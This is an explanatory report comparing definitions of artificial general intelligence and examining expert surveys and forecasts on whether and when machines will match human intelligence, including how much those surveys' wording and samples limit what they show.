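# Have machines matched general human intelligence? What AI researchers judge, and the evidence for and against

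## What it would mean for a machine to match human intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine with general intelligence at about the human level. General intelligence means competence across many kinds of cognitive task, including unfamiliar ones. A program that can only play chess doesn't have it, even if it beats every grandmaster.

In 2026 prominent people disagreed in public about whether AGI already existed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January that AI systems were "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026). In March Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. In September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that its new model Astra might have brought AGI about or made it imminent, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. They disagreed partly about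 what machines can do and partly about what "AGI" means. Huang was answering a podcaster who had proposed an unusual test, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* that few AI researchers would accept that test.

The machines in question are mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Developers adjust the values until the network predicts text well, then usually train it further to follow instructions and reason in steps. An agent is a model set up to act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

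Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The early editions of one well-known benchmark, ARC-AGI, consist of puzzles on grids of coloured cells. The test-taker sees a few grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The harness is the software around a model during a test, and it controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often keep the inner workings secret and the parts may not separate cleanly. They concede that the same model then counts as more intelligent inside a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

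### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference. He meant systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could take the place of a human mind in almost any operation. The paper attracted little notice. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the same term, without knowing of Gubrud, for a book that the researcher Ben Goertzel was preparing. Goertzel had considered "real AI" and "strong AI". Kahn writes that Goertzel and his collaborators wanted a name that would distinguish their goal from the machine learning of the day, in which a system could handle only the one task it was trained for.

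Generality and level of ability were separate ideas at that stage, and Musser argues that they still should be. The first LLMs were general but barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic. Goertzel himself calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

Companies later added economic criteria to definitions of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter ties AGI to economically valuable work. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not restate the charter's definition.

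### The choices inside "human level"

The most obvious choice is which humans to compare the machine with. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes the median person on most cognitive tasks as its standard. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would score a machine by the percentage of that sample it outperforms on each of ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Most people would fall short of the median on at least one of the ten. If the scores were independent, only about one adult in a thousand would beat the median on all of them (one half multiplied by itself ten times). The true share must be higher, because human test scores correlate.

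An earlier DeepMind scheme, the Levels of AGI by Morris and colleagues, compares machines with a different population, skilled adults. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one above everybody. The choice of population can change the result a good deal. Most adults speak no Hungarian, so a machine that knows a few phrases would beat the median adult but lose badly to the median translator. *From AGI to ASI* equates its median human with the Competent level, which makes the distinction easy to miss.

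Other definitions are more demanding. One collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires a machine to outdo "the smartest humans" at all cognitive skills. An even higher standard, which no person meets, is to match all experts combined, including surgeons, tax lawyers and violinists. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues explicitly reject this standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) because they want to compare machines with one well-educated individual.

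*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that "human" is not a well-defined comparison class because nobody has fixed the list of tasks, the way to combine abilities, or the time and resources allowed. That is a good reason for researchers to state their choices, but they can still compare a machine with a particular group of people on a particular set of tasks.

Machines can be compared with humans on single tasks or on whole occupations. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers about both. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more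 cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The gap is surprising because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks.

Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. The wording may have caused it, or respondents may think of a job as more than its tasks. The lead-up to the questions also differed, since only the FAOL respondents first had to predict dates for particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon. Whatever the cause, a forecast for "human-level AI" is hard to interpret without knowing which question the forecaster answered.

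The definitions also differ on whether physical skill counts. HLMI includes physical work such as surgery and truck driving, because it covers every task except insofar as being human is itself an advantage, as with sitting on a jury. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "its actuators or sensors". By their definition, a machine could reach AGI and still fail the test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed, which is to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

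Comparing machines with humans also requires choosing how long to measure performance, because that choice can change which one does better. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns fast but can do little, while the adult can do much more, largely thanks to experience. In their numerical example, one agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 points a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every round. The first agent leads by 90 points to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000.

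Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it using a general ability that could also be used to learn many other things. A chess program may play well using methods that don't carry over to other tasks.

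### The definitions side by side

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any agent, human or not. In their set-up, an agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time, while none and two are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. The designer of an environment can reward anything, from winning a game to solving a puzzle, so nearly any task can be set up this way. *From AGI to ASI* describes the resulting score as the agent's average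 performance across all computable tasks.

An imaginary system shows how far the definitions diverge. It beats specialists at mathematics and does other desk work about as well as a capable adult, but it forgets everything when a session ends and cannot cook a meal.

| Source | Wording | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter, intelligence | "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" | It gets a score; there is no pass mark |
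| OpenAI, AGI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Probably not |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | No |
| Grace and colleagues, FAOL | For each occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" | No, if it is the best that anyone could build |
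| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | No |

The system does not qualify as HLMI because cooking is a task and the system cannot do it, even if it is very good at mathematics. FAOL is slightly different because it concerns what people could build, and separate machines could do separate jobs. A world with this system and a good robot cook would be closer to FAOL than a world with this system alone.

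Hendrycks and colleagues would disregard the cooking but treat the forgetting as disqualifying. They give equal weight to ten abilities, one of which is storing new long-term memories. A system that stores none can score at most 90%, and AGI requires 100%. They discuss such a system and compare its condition to amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) draws the same conclusion about definitions that require parity across the full range of human abilities, since strength in one ability cannot make up for a gap in another.

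OpenAI's definition is harder to apply. It requires only "most" work, so a machine that can't cook could still qualify, but the charter does not specify whether to count jobs, hours or wages. A worker who woke every morning with no memory of the day before could hold few jobs unless somebody else kept track, and that dependence does not fit well with "highly autonomous". A determined defender could still argue that machines meet the definition by dividing jobs into pieces short enough to finish in one session.

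The forgetting would lower a machine's Legg and Hutter score in every environment that lasts longer than a session. The score places all agents on one continuous scale, so it gives no yes-or-no answer about whether a machine matches human intelligence. Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that practical problems must be solved before their definition can become a usable test.

A harness could save notes at the end of each of the system's sessions and load them at the start of the next, without changing the model. Under Burnell and colleagues' approach, the notes are part of the system, so it remembers if it does well enough on memory tasks with their help. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", and doubt that reloading long stretches of text can support work that draws on days or weeks of context. Two careful testers could therefore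 agree on everything the same model did and still disagree about whether it remembers.

### Whether people are general

Most of these definitions measure generality by comparison with humans. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. They include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent critic of LLMs. They argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks survival required, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, even though chess is much easier to program. In their view, humans are bad at chess, and Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human player in history, is good only compared with other people. He loses to programs that are not especially difficult to write.

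Chollet makes a milder version of the point with an analogy to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and people who do well at one tend to do well at the others, so "fitness" is a real and useful idea. But the same body would be helpless on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits, some of them unexpected. People can find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

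The usual answer is that general does not mean universal. Hassabis gave this answer to LeCun, The Decoder reported. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that time, memory and attention are always limited, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

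Hassabis's distinction holds, but his argument seems weaker. With unlimited time and memory, even a very simple computer can run any program, including any learning program, so generality in that sense does not single out brains. One can still sensibly ask whether a machine matches people across the things people do, even if those things are a small part of everything that could be done. Goldfeder and colleagues also keep people as a reference point. They would replace AGI with the goal of a machine that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. Much of their objection is to the word "general", which they think misleads the field about its aim.

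### "Not yet", "not this way" and "never"

Someone who doubts that machines are as intelligent as people may mean that machines have not matched people yet, that current methods will never produce a machine that does, or that no machine ever could. People often treat these claims as one, but evidence for one may give little support to another.

Hassabis's remark at Davos means "not yet", and according to The Decoder he also thinks AGI is possible within about five years. By Fortune's account, LeCun went further at Davos, where he and another expert said that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. He still thinks machines could get there, since he and his co-authors recommend another route to superhuman ability. That route uses world models, which are internal representations that let a system predict what would happen if circumstances or actions were different. René Descartes, whom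 Chollet quotes, represents the "never" position. He wrote in 1637 that machines might equal or surpass people at some things but "would inevitably fail in others".

If no machine can match people, then LLMs cannot, and if LLMs cannot, then today's LLMs have not. The reverse inferences do not hold. A test that today's best model fails is evidence that LLMs have not matched people yet, but the next model may pass it. Showing that current methods will never suffice requires a reason why more training of the same kind would not close the gap. It also requires a definition of "current methods", since an LLM with a new memory component might or might not count. Showing that no machine can match people requires an argument that covers designs nobody has thought of yet.

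Even the answer "not yet" depends on whose standard is used and when it was set. The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. He still thinks they can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

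## What surveys of AI researchers have asked and found

Pollsters have been asking computer scientists about human-level machines for more than fifty years. Most of their questions are about when such machines will arrive or whether current methods will be enough to build them. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether AGI already exists, and just over a fifth said it does.

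### When machines will reach human level

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 computer scientists on when a computer would show adult human-level intelligence. Most thought it would take at least twenty years. Four decades later the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people in and around AI when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2040. Müller and Bostrom called this "high-level machine intelligence", and AI Impacts later used the same phrase for a much higher standard.

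AI Impacts asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It kept nearly all the questions the same through the first three rounds, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the answers can be compared. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022, 738 people from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, took part. In 2023, AI Impacts added four more venues and got 2,778 respondents. Grace and colleagues report that people from the new venues gave similar answers to people from the original two, so adding venues probably doesn't explain why the forecasts changed.

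Half of the respondents who got the HLMI question estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The second version of the question produces later dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. The "50% date" is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

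Such an average can differ a lot from what a typical respondent thinks. If one researcher is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2100, their average curve reaches 50% in 2030 and stays there for seventy years. The answers in 2023 also varied widely, so the published dates do not represent a shared opinion. The method cannot express the view that HLMI already exists, because Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, which start from a probability of zero at the moment of the survey.

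Respondents in 2016 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and a year of broad progress in AI, it was 2047, and respondents also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. The forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then to 2116 in 2023.

Forecasts for narrower milestones changed much less than the forecast for HLMI, which researchers brought forward by 13 years. AI Impacts also asked when 39 particular tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling LEGO from instructions, would become feasible. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it within a year of choosing to try. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. Part of the difference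 from HLMI arises because a date decades away has more room to move than one five years away. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had moved later since then.

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. AI Impacts e-mailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. The responses were 21 months old at publication and predate every model released in 2025 and 2026.

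The same surveys also give an indirect forecast based on researchers' experience in their own areas. AI Impacts asked people which area of AI they had worked in longest, and how much of the way to human-level performance that area had come since they started. If an area had come halfway in ten years, the same pace would take it the rest of the way in another ten. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years that the direct question gave for HLMI and far short of the 93 years for FAOL.

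The projection assumes a constant pace, but 60% of the 2023 respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 17% thought it had been faster in the first half. If that acceleration continued, the remaining distance would take less than 19 years. At least half of the respondents thought their own area had not yet reached human level, since anyone who thought it had would have had no distance left to project. They were judging separate areas, though, and machines could reach human level in each one without anyone having built a single general system.

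### Asking when experts will agree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, puts questions about AI to a standing panel that includes computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. In April and May 2026, it asked for the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under the Institute's demanding definition, AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert put the chance at 80%. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert's date, assuming most panelists do come to agree, was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047.

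The 2050 date leaves out the chance that agreement never comes. If there is an 80% chance of agreement this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, then the chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40%. This figure is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions. The date by which the panel would consider agreement as likely as not is therefore somewhat later than 2050.

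The panel also made a nearer-term forecast about software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened, the best time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of it reaching eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. The typical expert on the panel therefore expects models to complete a full day's programming task fairly reliably about twenty years before most experts agree that AGI exists.

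Questions about what experts will agree on have caused confusion before. In an earlier round, the Institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average prediction was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported this on his blog as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, and the Institute's own report had originally done much the same. The Institute has since corrected its wording, according to a reader's comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel.

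The two statements can differ widely. An expert who is sure that progress will be slow, and gives rapid progress almost no chance, should still answer 23% if she expects 23% of her colleagues to see it differently. Similarly, a machine could meet the Institute's definition of AGI years before most of the panel accepted that it had, or the panel could agree that a machine had met the definition before one actually did.

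*Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, from Imagining the Digital Future, reports a group of experts' answers to a similar question, whether there will be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI has been achieved. Of these experts, 45% considered this likely and 49% unlikely. Some of them may doubt it because a consensus requires agreement on what counts as AGI as well as better machines, and the public dispute of 2026 over whether AGI has arrived suggests that people don't yet agree.

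### Whether current methods are enough

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published a report on the future of the field by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. It also surveyed the wider AI community and got 475 responses. Most respondents worked mainly in academia (67%) or corporate research (19%) (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

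The best-known question was how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" is to produce AGI. Scaling up means using the same methods with bigger models, more data and more computing power. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The question covered every current approach, but some press accounts narrowed it to LLMs. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as being about scaling up LLMs, and RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* likewise reported doubts about LLMs. These accounts are right about LLMs, since anyone who doubts that scaling any current approach will lead to AGI must doubt it of LLMs too. They omit that these respondents also doubted the other methods already in use.

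Researchers who answered "unlikely" doubted that this approach would lead to AGI, but they may hold very different views about timing. One may expect AGI within ten years from an LLM with some new component, while another may think it is a century off. Neither was asked what today's systems can do.

It is also unclear how many people the 76% represents. Live Science treats it as a share of all 475 respondents, but AAAI let respondents choose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Slightly more than 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose the gap between perception and reality, and 31% chose embodied AI (machines that act in the physical world). If the share who chose the AGI theme was in the same range, the 76% is based on about 150 to 260 people. They may also have had stronger opinions about AGI than their colleagues.

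AAAI's chapter on AGI gives reasons for doubt. According to The Decoder's summary, current systems struggle to plan over long periods, cannot learn continuously and lack anything like human episodic memory, which is memory of particular events. The chapter also describes them as weak at reasoning about cause and effect and at dealing with the real world, despite large improvements in handling speech and images. These are the judgements of the panel that wrote the chapter, and the 76% who doubted scaling may have had different reasons.

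Other parts of the survey suggest what respondents thought was missing. AAAI asked what share of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Symbolic AI works with explicit statements and rules, as when a program derives a theorem from axioms, whereas an LLM's knowledge is spread across its adjustable values. Nearly 62% of those who answered put the minimum at half or more, even though the leading systems at the time were mostly neural networks. But these answers came from people who chose the reasoning theme, 79% of whom said that reasoning was relevant to their own research. The panel was less definite, and its chapter on reasoning lists as an open question whether AGI-level reasoning needs further breakthroughs beyond both LLMs and traditional symbolic methods.

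Three-quarters of respondents who chose embodied AI agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, and 72% thought robotics was useful or essential for studying it. In its chapter on the subject, the panel made one of the few plain statements about machines of the time, that nobody could yet build an agent that acts in a real environment with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. The panel added that researchers might already have some or even most of the building blocks, and that there seemed to be no intrinsic obstacle.

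AAAI came closest to asking about present abilities when it asked respondents whether the current perception of AI's capabilities matches the reality, and 79% disagreed that it does. The statement doesn't specify whether AI is overrated or underrated, so a researcher who thought that the public underrated AI should also have disagreed. The chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, interprets the answers to mean that people overrate AI. A later question on the same theme supports that interpretation, since 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research. But researchers who believe that the public overrates AI may still disagree about how good it is.

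### Whether AGI exists already

Cybernews ran its survey online from 1 to 9 October 2026. All 103 participants had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, though not necessarily peer-reviewed ones. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was originally trained for. This definition is close to the one used in this report. It sets a lower standard than HLMI because the machine does not have to be cheaper than a person or do physical work.

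According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press account, 22.3% of the researchers surveyed said that AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five years. About three in ten chose a later date or gave no date, and 3.9% thought AGI was impossible. Most therefore did not think that machines had reached AGI, but two-thirds thought they had or would within about five years.

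Cybernews also asked what reaching AGI would take. Of the 103 respondents, 52.4% said a fundamental breakthrough is necessary, 19.4% said current methods are sufficient, and 26.2% said they might be. These answers do not fit perfectly with the first set. The percentages correspond to 23 people who said AGI exists and 20 who said current methods are enough. At least three people therefore said AGI exists without saying current methods are enough, even though any existing AGI was presumably built with them. They may have misread the question or answered it loosely.

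The survey questions differ too much to conclude from the 52.4% and AAAI's 76% that researchers became less sceptical in the eighteen months between. Someone could think that scaling alone will fail and still expect steady improvement of existing methods to succeed without a fundamental breakthrough. The groups also differ, with 43.7% of the Cybernews respondents in Europe and 21.4% in North America, compared with 19% and 53% in AAAI's survey.

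Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French account of the survey, treats the minority who think that AGI exists as a sign of continuing disagreement about its definition and about how mature the technology is. If the respondents followed the definition that Cybernews used, differing definitions can't fully explain the split, though they would still have had to decide how wide the range of tasks must be and how well trained the person is. The respondents did distinguish AGI from superintelligence, meaning a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts across many intellectual fields. Only 5.9% said that superintelligence exists, and 69.6% said that reaching it would take a breakthrough.

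Even a perfectly random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the 22.3% figure. The survey is good evidence that some published researchers think AGI has arrived, but weaker evidence of how many do.

The table sets out the main surveys. For the AI Impacts rounds, the answers are the dates at which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Answer |
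|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | 67 computer scientists | When will a computer show intelligence at the adult human level? | Most said 20 years or more |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people in and around AI | When will machines do most professions as well as a typical person? | 2040 (median date for even odds) |
| AI Impacts, in Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 AI researchers | When will HLMI and FAOL be feasible? | HLMI 2061, FAOL 2136 |
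| AI Impacts, in Grace and colleagues | June–August 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Same | HLMI 2060, FAOL 2164 |
| AI Impacts, in Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers (1,714 answered on HLMI, 774 on FAOL) | Same | HLMI 2047, FAOL 2116 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Same | HLMI 2042, FAOL 2098 |
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | 475 people, 67% of them academics; each chose which themes to answer | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
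| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Will most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | 80% chance; 2050 (medians) |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | October 2026 | 103 researchers with AI papers | Does AGI exist now, and if not, when will it? | 22.3% said that it exists |

### New ideas, novels and songs

Several of the 39 tasks on the AI Impacts list require what people would normally call creativity, though "imagination" is not itself a task. They include artistic tasks, such as writing a novel that makes the New York Times bestseller list or a song that reaches the Top 40, and intellectual ones, such as proving a publishable mathematical theorem or finding the equations that govern a virtual world.

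In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to do the artistic tasks fairly soon. Grace and colleagues plotted the forecasts on two charts with different time scales. The chart for nearer dates, which runs to about 2035, includes the bestselling novel, the hit song, and a new song that listeners could not tell from the real work of a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift.

The chart shows more distant dates for only four of the 39 tasks. Three require original research: proving publishable theorems, producing a machine-learning paper, and solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The fourth is installing the wiring in a house. Researchers therefore gave their longest forecasts both to creative work and to a job that is difficult for machines for other reasons.

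On the list, replicating a machine-learning paper appears in the chart of nearer dates, and producing one appears in the chart of more distant dates. Both tasks involve programming and running experiments, but only the second requires the machine to find something worth reporting. Researchers may have seen coming up with new results as a separate difficulty. The different dates don't prove this, because writing a good paper also takes more steps, any of which can go wrong.

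The forecasts about songs and novels are weaker evidence that researchers expect machines to have new ideas. A machine could write a bestseller by closely following the conventions of a popular genre, and a song passes for Taylor Swift's by resembling her existing songs. Researchers who forecast that machines would soon do these things were not necessarily forecasting that machines would create a new kind of novel or song.

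The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked its panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, and the experts disagreed widely. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the top quartile gave an 81% chance that AI will solve one or substantially assist in solving one by 2040, while the bottom quartile gave 30%. This condition is much easier to meet than the one in the AI Impacts version, since a mathematician who had the central idea herself and used an AI system to check hundreds of cases might count as having had substantial assistance.

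The panel disagreed even more, in relative terms, about medicine. The top quartile forecast that drugs discovered by AI would account for half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and the bottom quartile forecast a tenth. Sales also depend on clinical trials, regulators and prices, so an expert could give a low figure while thinking highly of AI's ability to invent drugs.

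## How much the surveys show about today's machines

People often sum up these surveys by saying that most AI researchers judge that machines have not matched human intelligence. The Cybernews poll supports that directly, but only 103 researchers took part. The larger surveys asked about future dates or about methods, so anyone who draws the same conclusion from them has to assume that:

1. researchers who give a future date, or doubt a method, think that machines have not got there yet;
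2. different wording would have produced much the same answers;
3. the people who answered resemble AI researchers in general and said what they think;
4. the answers still apply to the machines of late 2026.

Someone who also wants to treat researchers' opinions as evidence about the machines has to assume that researchers judge progress well.

### From a future date to "not yet"

The combined forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027, and so about a 90% chance that machines would still fall short then. But such an average can differ from what a typical respondent thinks.

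In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to the individual answers in the raw data. Among respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become as likely as not, the median answer was 20 years. Roughly 85% said seven years or more, which means 2030 or later. So a large majority of this group thought in 2023 that HLMI would probably not be feasible in 2026.

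HLMI is a demanding standard, though, since a machine that fails at a single task doesn't meet it. A respondent could have believed that machines would soon reason as well as a capable adult and still have given a late date because they expected surgery to take longer. The 90% therefore doesn't apply to easier definitions. Any machine that qualified as HLMI would also meet those definitions, so a consistent forecaster who gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 must give AGI under an easier definition at least a 10% chance, and could give it much more.

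In AAAI's survey, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging a method, but developers had built the machines of the time with that method. Someone who believed that one of those machines was already AGI would hardly have given this answer, so these respondents presumably thought that AGI did not yet exist. The other 24% may have thought so too, since they could have expected scaling to succeed later.

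### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, people asked to name years put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities put them 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the two versions of the question at random, so the wording alone seems to have doubled the estimate. The raw answers from the group that gave probabilities also put even odds well beyond 17 years, with a median chance of HLMI of 30% within 20 years and 50% only at 40 years.

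Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by even more, 69 years. Some respondents may have misread the question about occupations. The survey told them to "think feasibility, not adoption", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists in forecasting can make this mistake, so can researchers spending a quarter of an hour on a questionnaire. Those who made it would have given later dates, because they would have allowed time for employers to adopt the machines.

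In Adamczewski's combined analysis of the two questions, the median expert gave a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. He also found evidence that the HLMI date has been reported far more widely than the later date for occupations, so the public may think experts expect such machines sooner than the survey as a whole supports.

The experts' estimates varied widely around the median. For 2048, the middle half gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%. They don't seem to have realised how far apart they were. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

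Grace and colleagues accept that if small changes in wording change the answers a lot, even the average answer may not be an accurate guide. This is a serious problem for predicting a date, but less so for the claim that machines have not yet matched general human intelligence, because the average answers to every version of the question put even odds at least 17 years away. But AI Impacts did not test different wordings of a direct question about the present, and answers to that could be just as sensitive. If Cybernews had used the definition of HLMI, for example, fewer than 22.3% of its respondents would presumably have said that such machines exist.

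### Who answered, and what they might gain

In 2023 AI Impacts e-mailed 18,459 working addresses and got replies from 15% of them. The other 85% could hold different views, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives several reasons to think that non-response did not distort the results much. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people had little chance to opt in or out because of their opinions. Respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward, and 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. A similarly sized survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%.

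Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample either. This eases the concern about bias, but it also means that few respondents had studied the question closely.

AI Impacts also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, but HLMI forecasts did not differ significantly by citation count.

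Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and AI Impacts says they were 84% as likely as average to respond. They made up about 39% of those in the HLMI results whose region AI Impacts recorded. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise that share to about 46% and make the average date roughly a year earlier, which is a small change compared with the effect of wording.

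The shortage of company researchers could matter more. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the staff of leading AI companies about scenarios of explosive growth, in which AI systems speed up AI research. The group was small and the question was about the future, but the result suggests that a mostly academic sample will lean towards caution.

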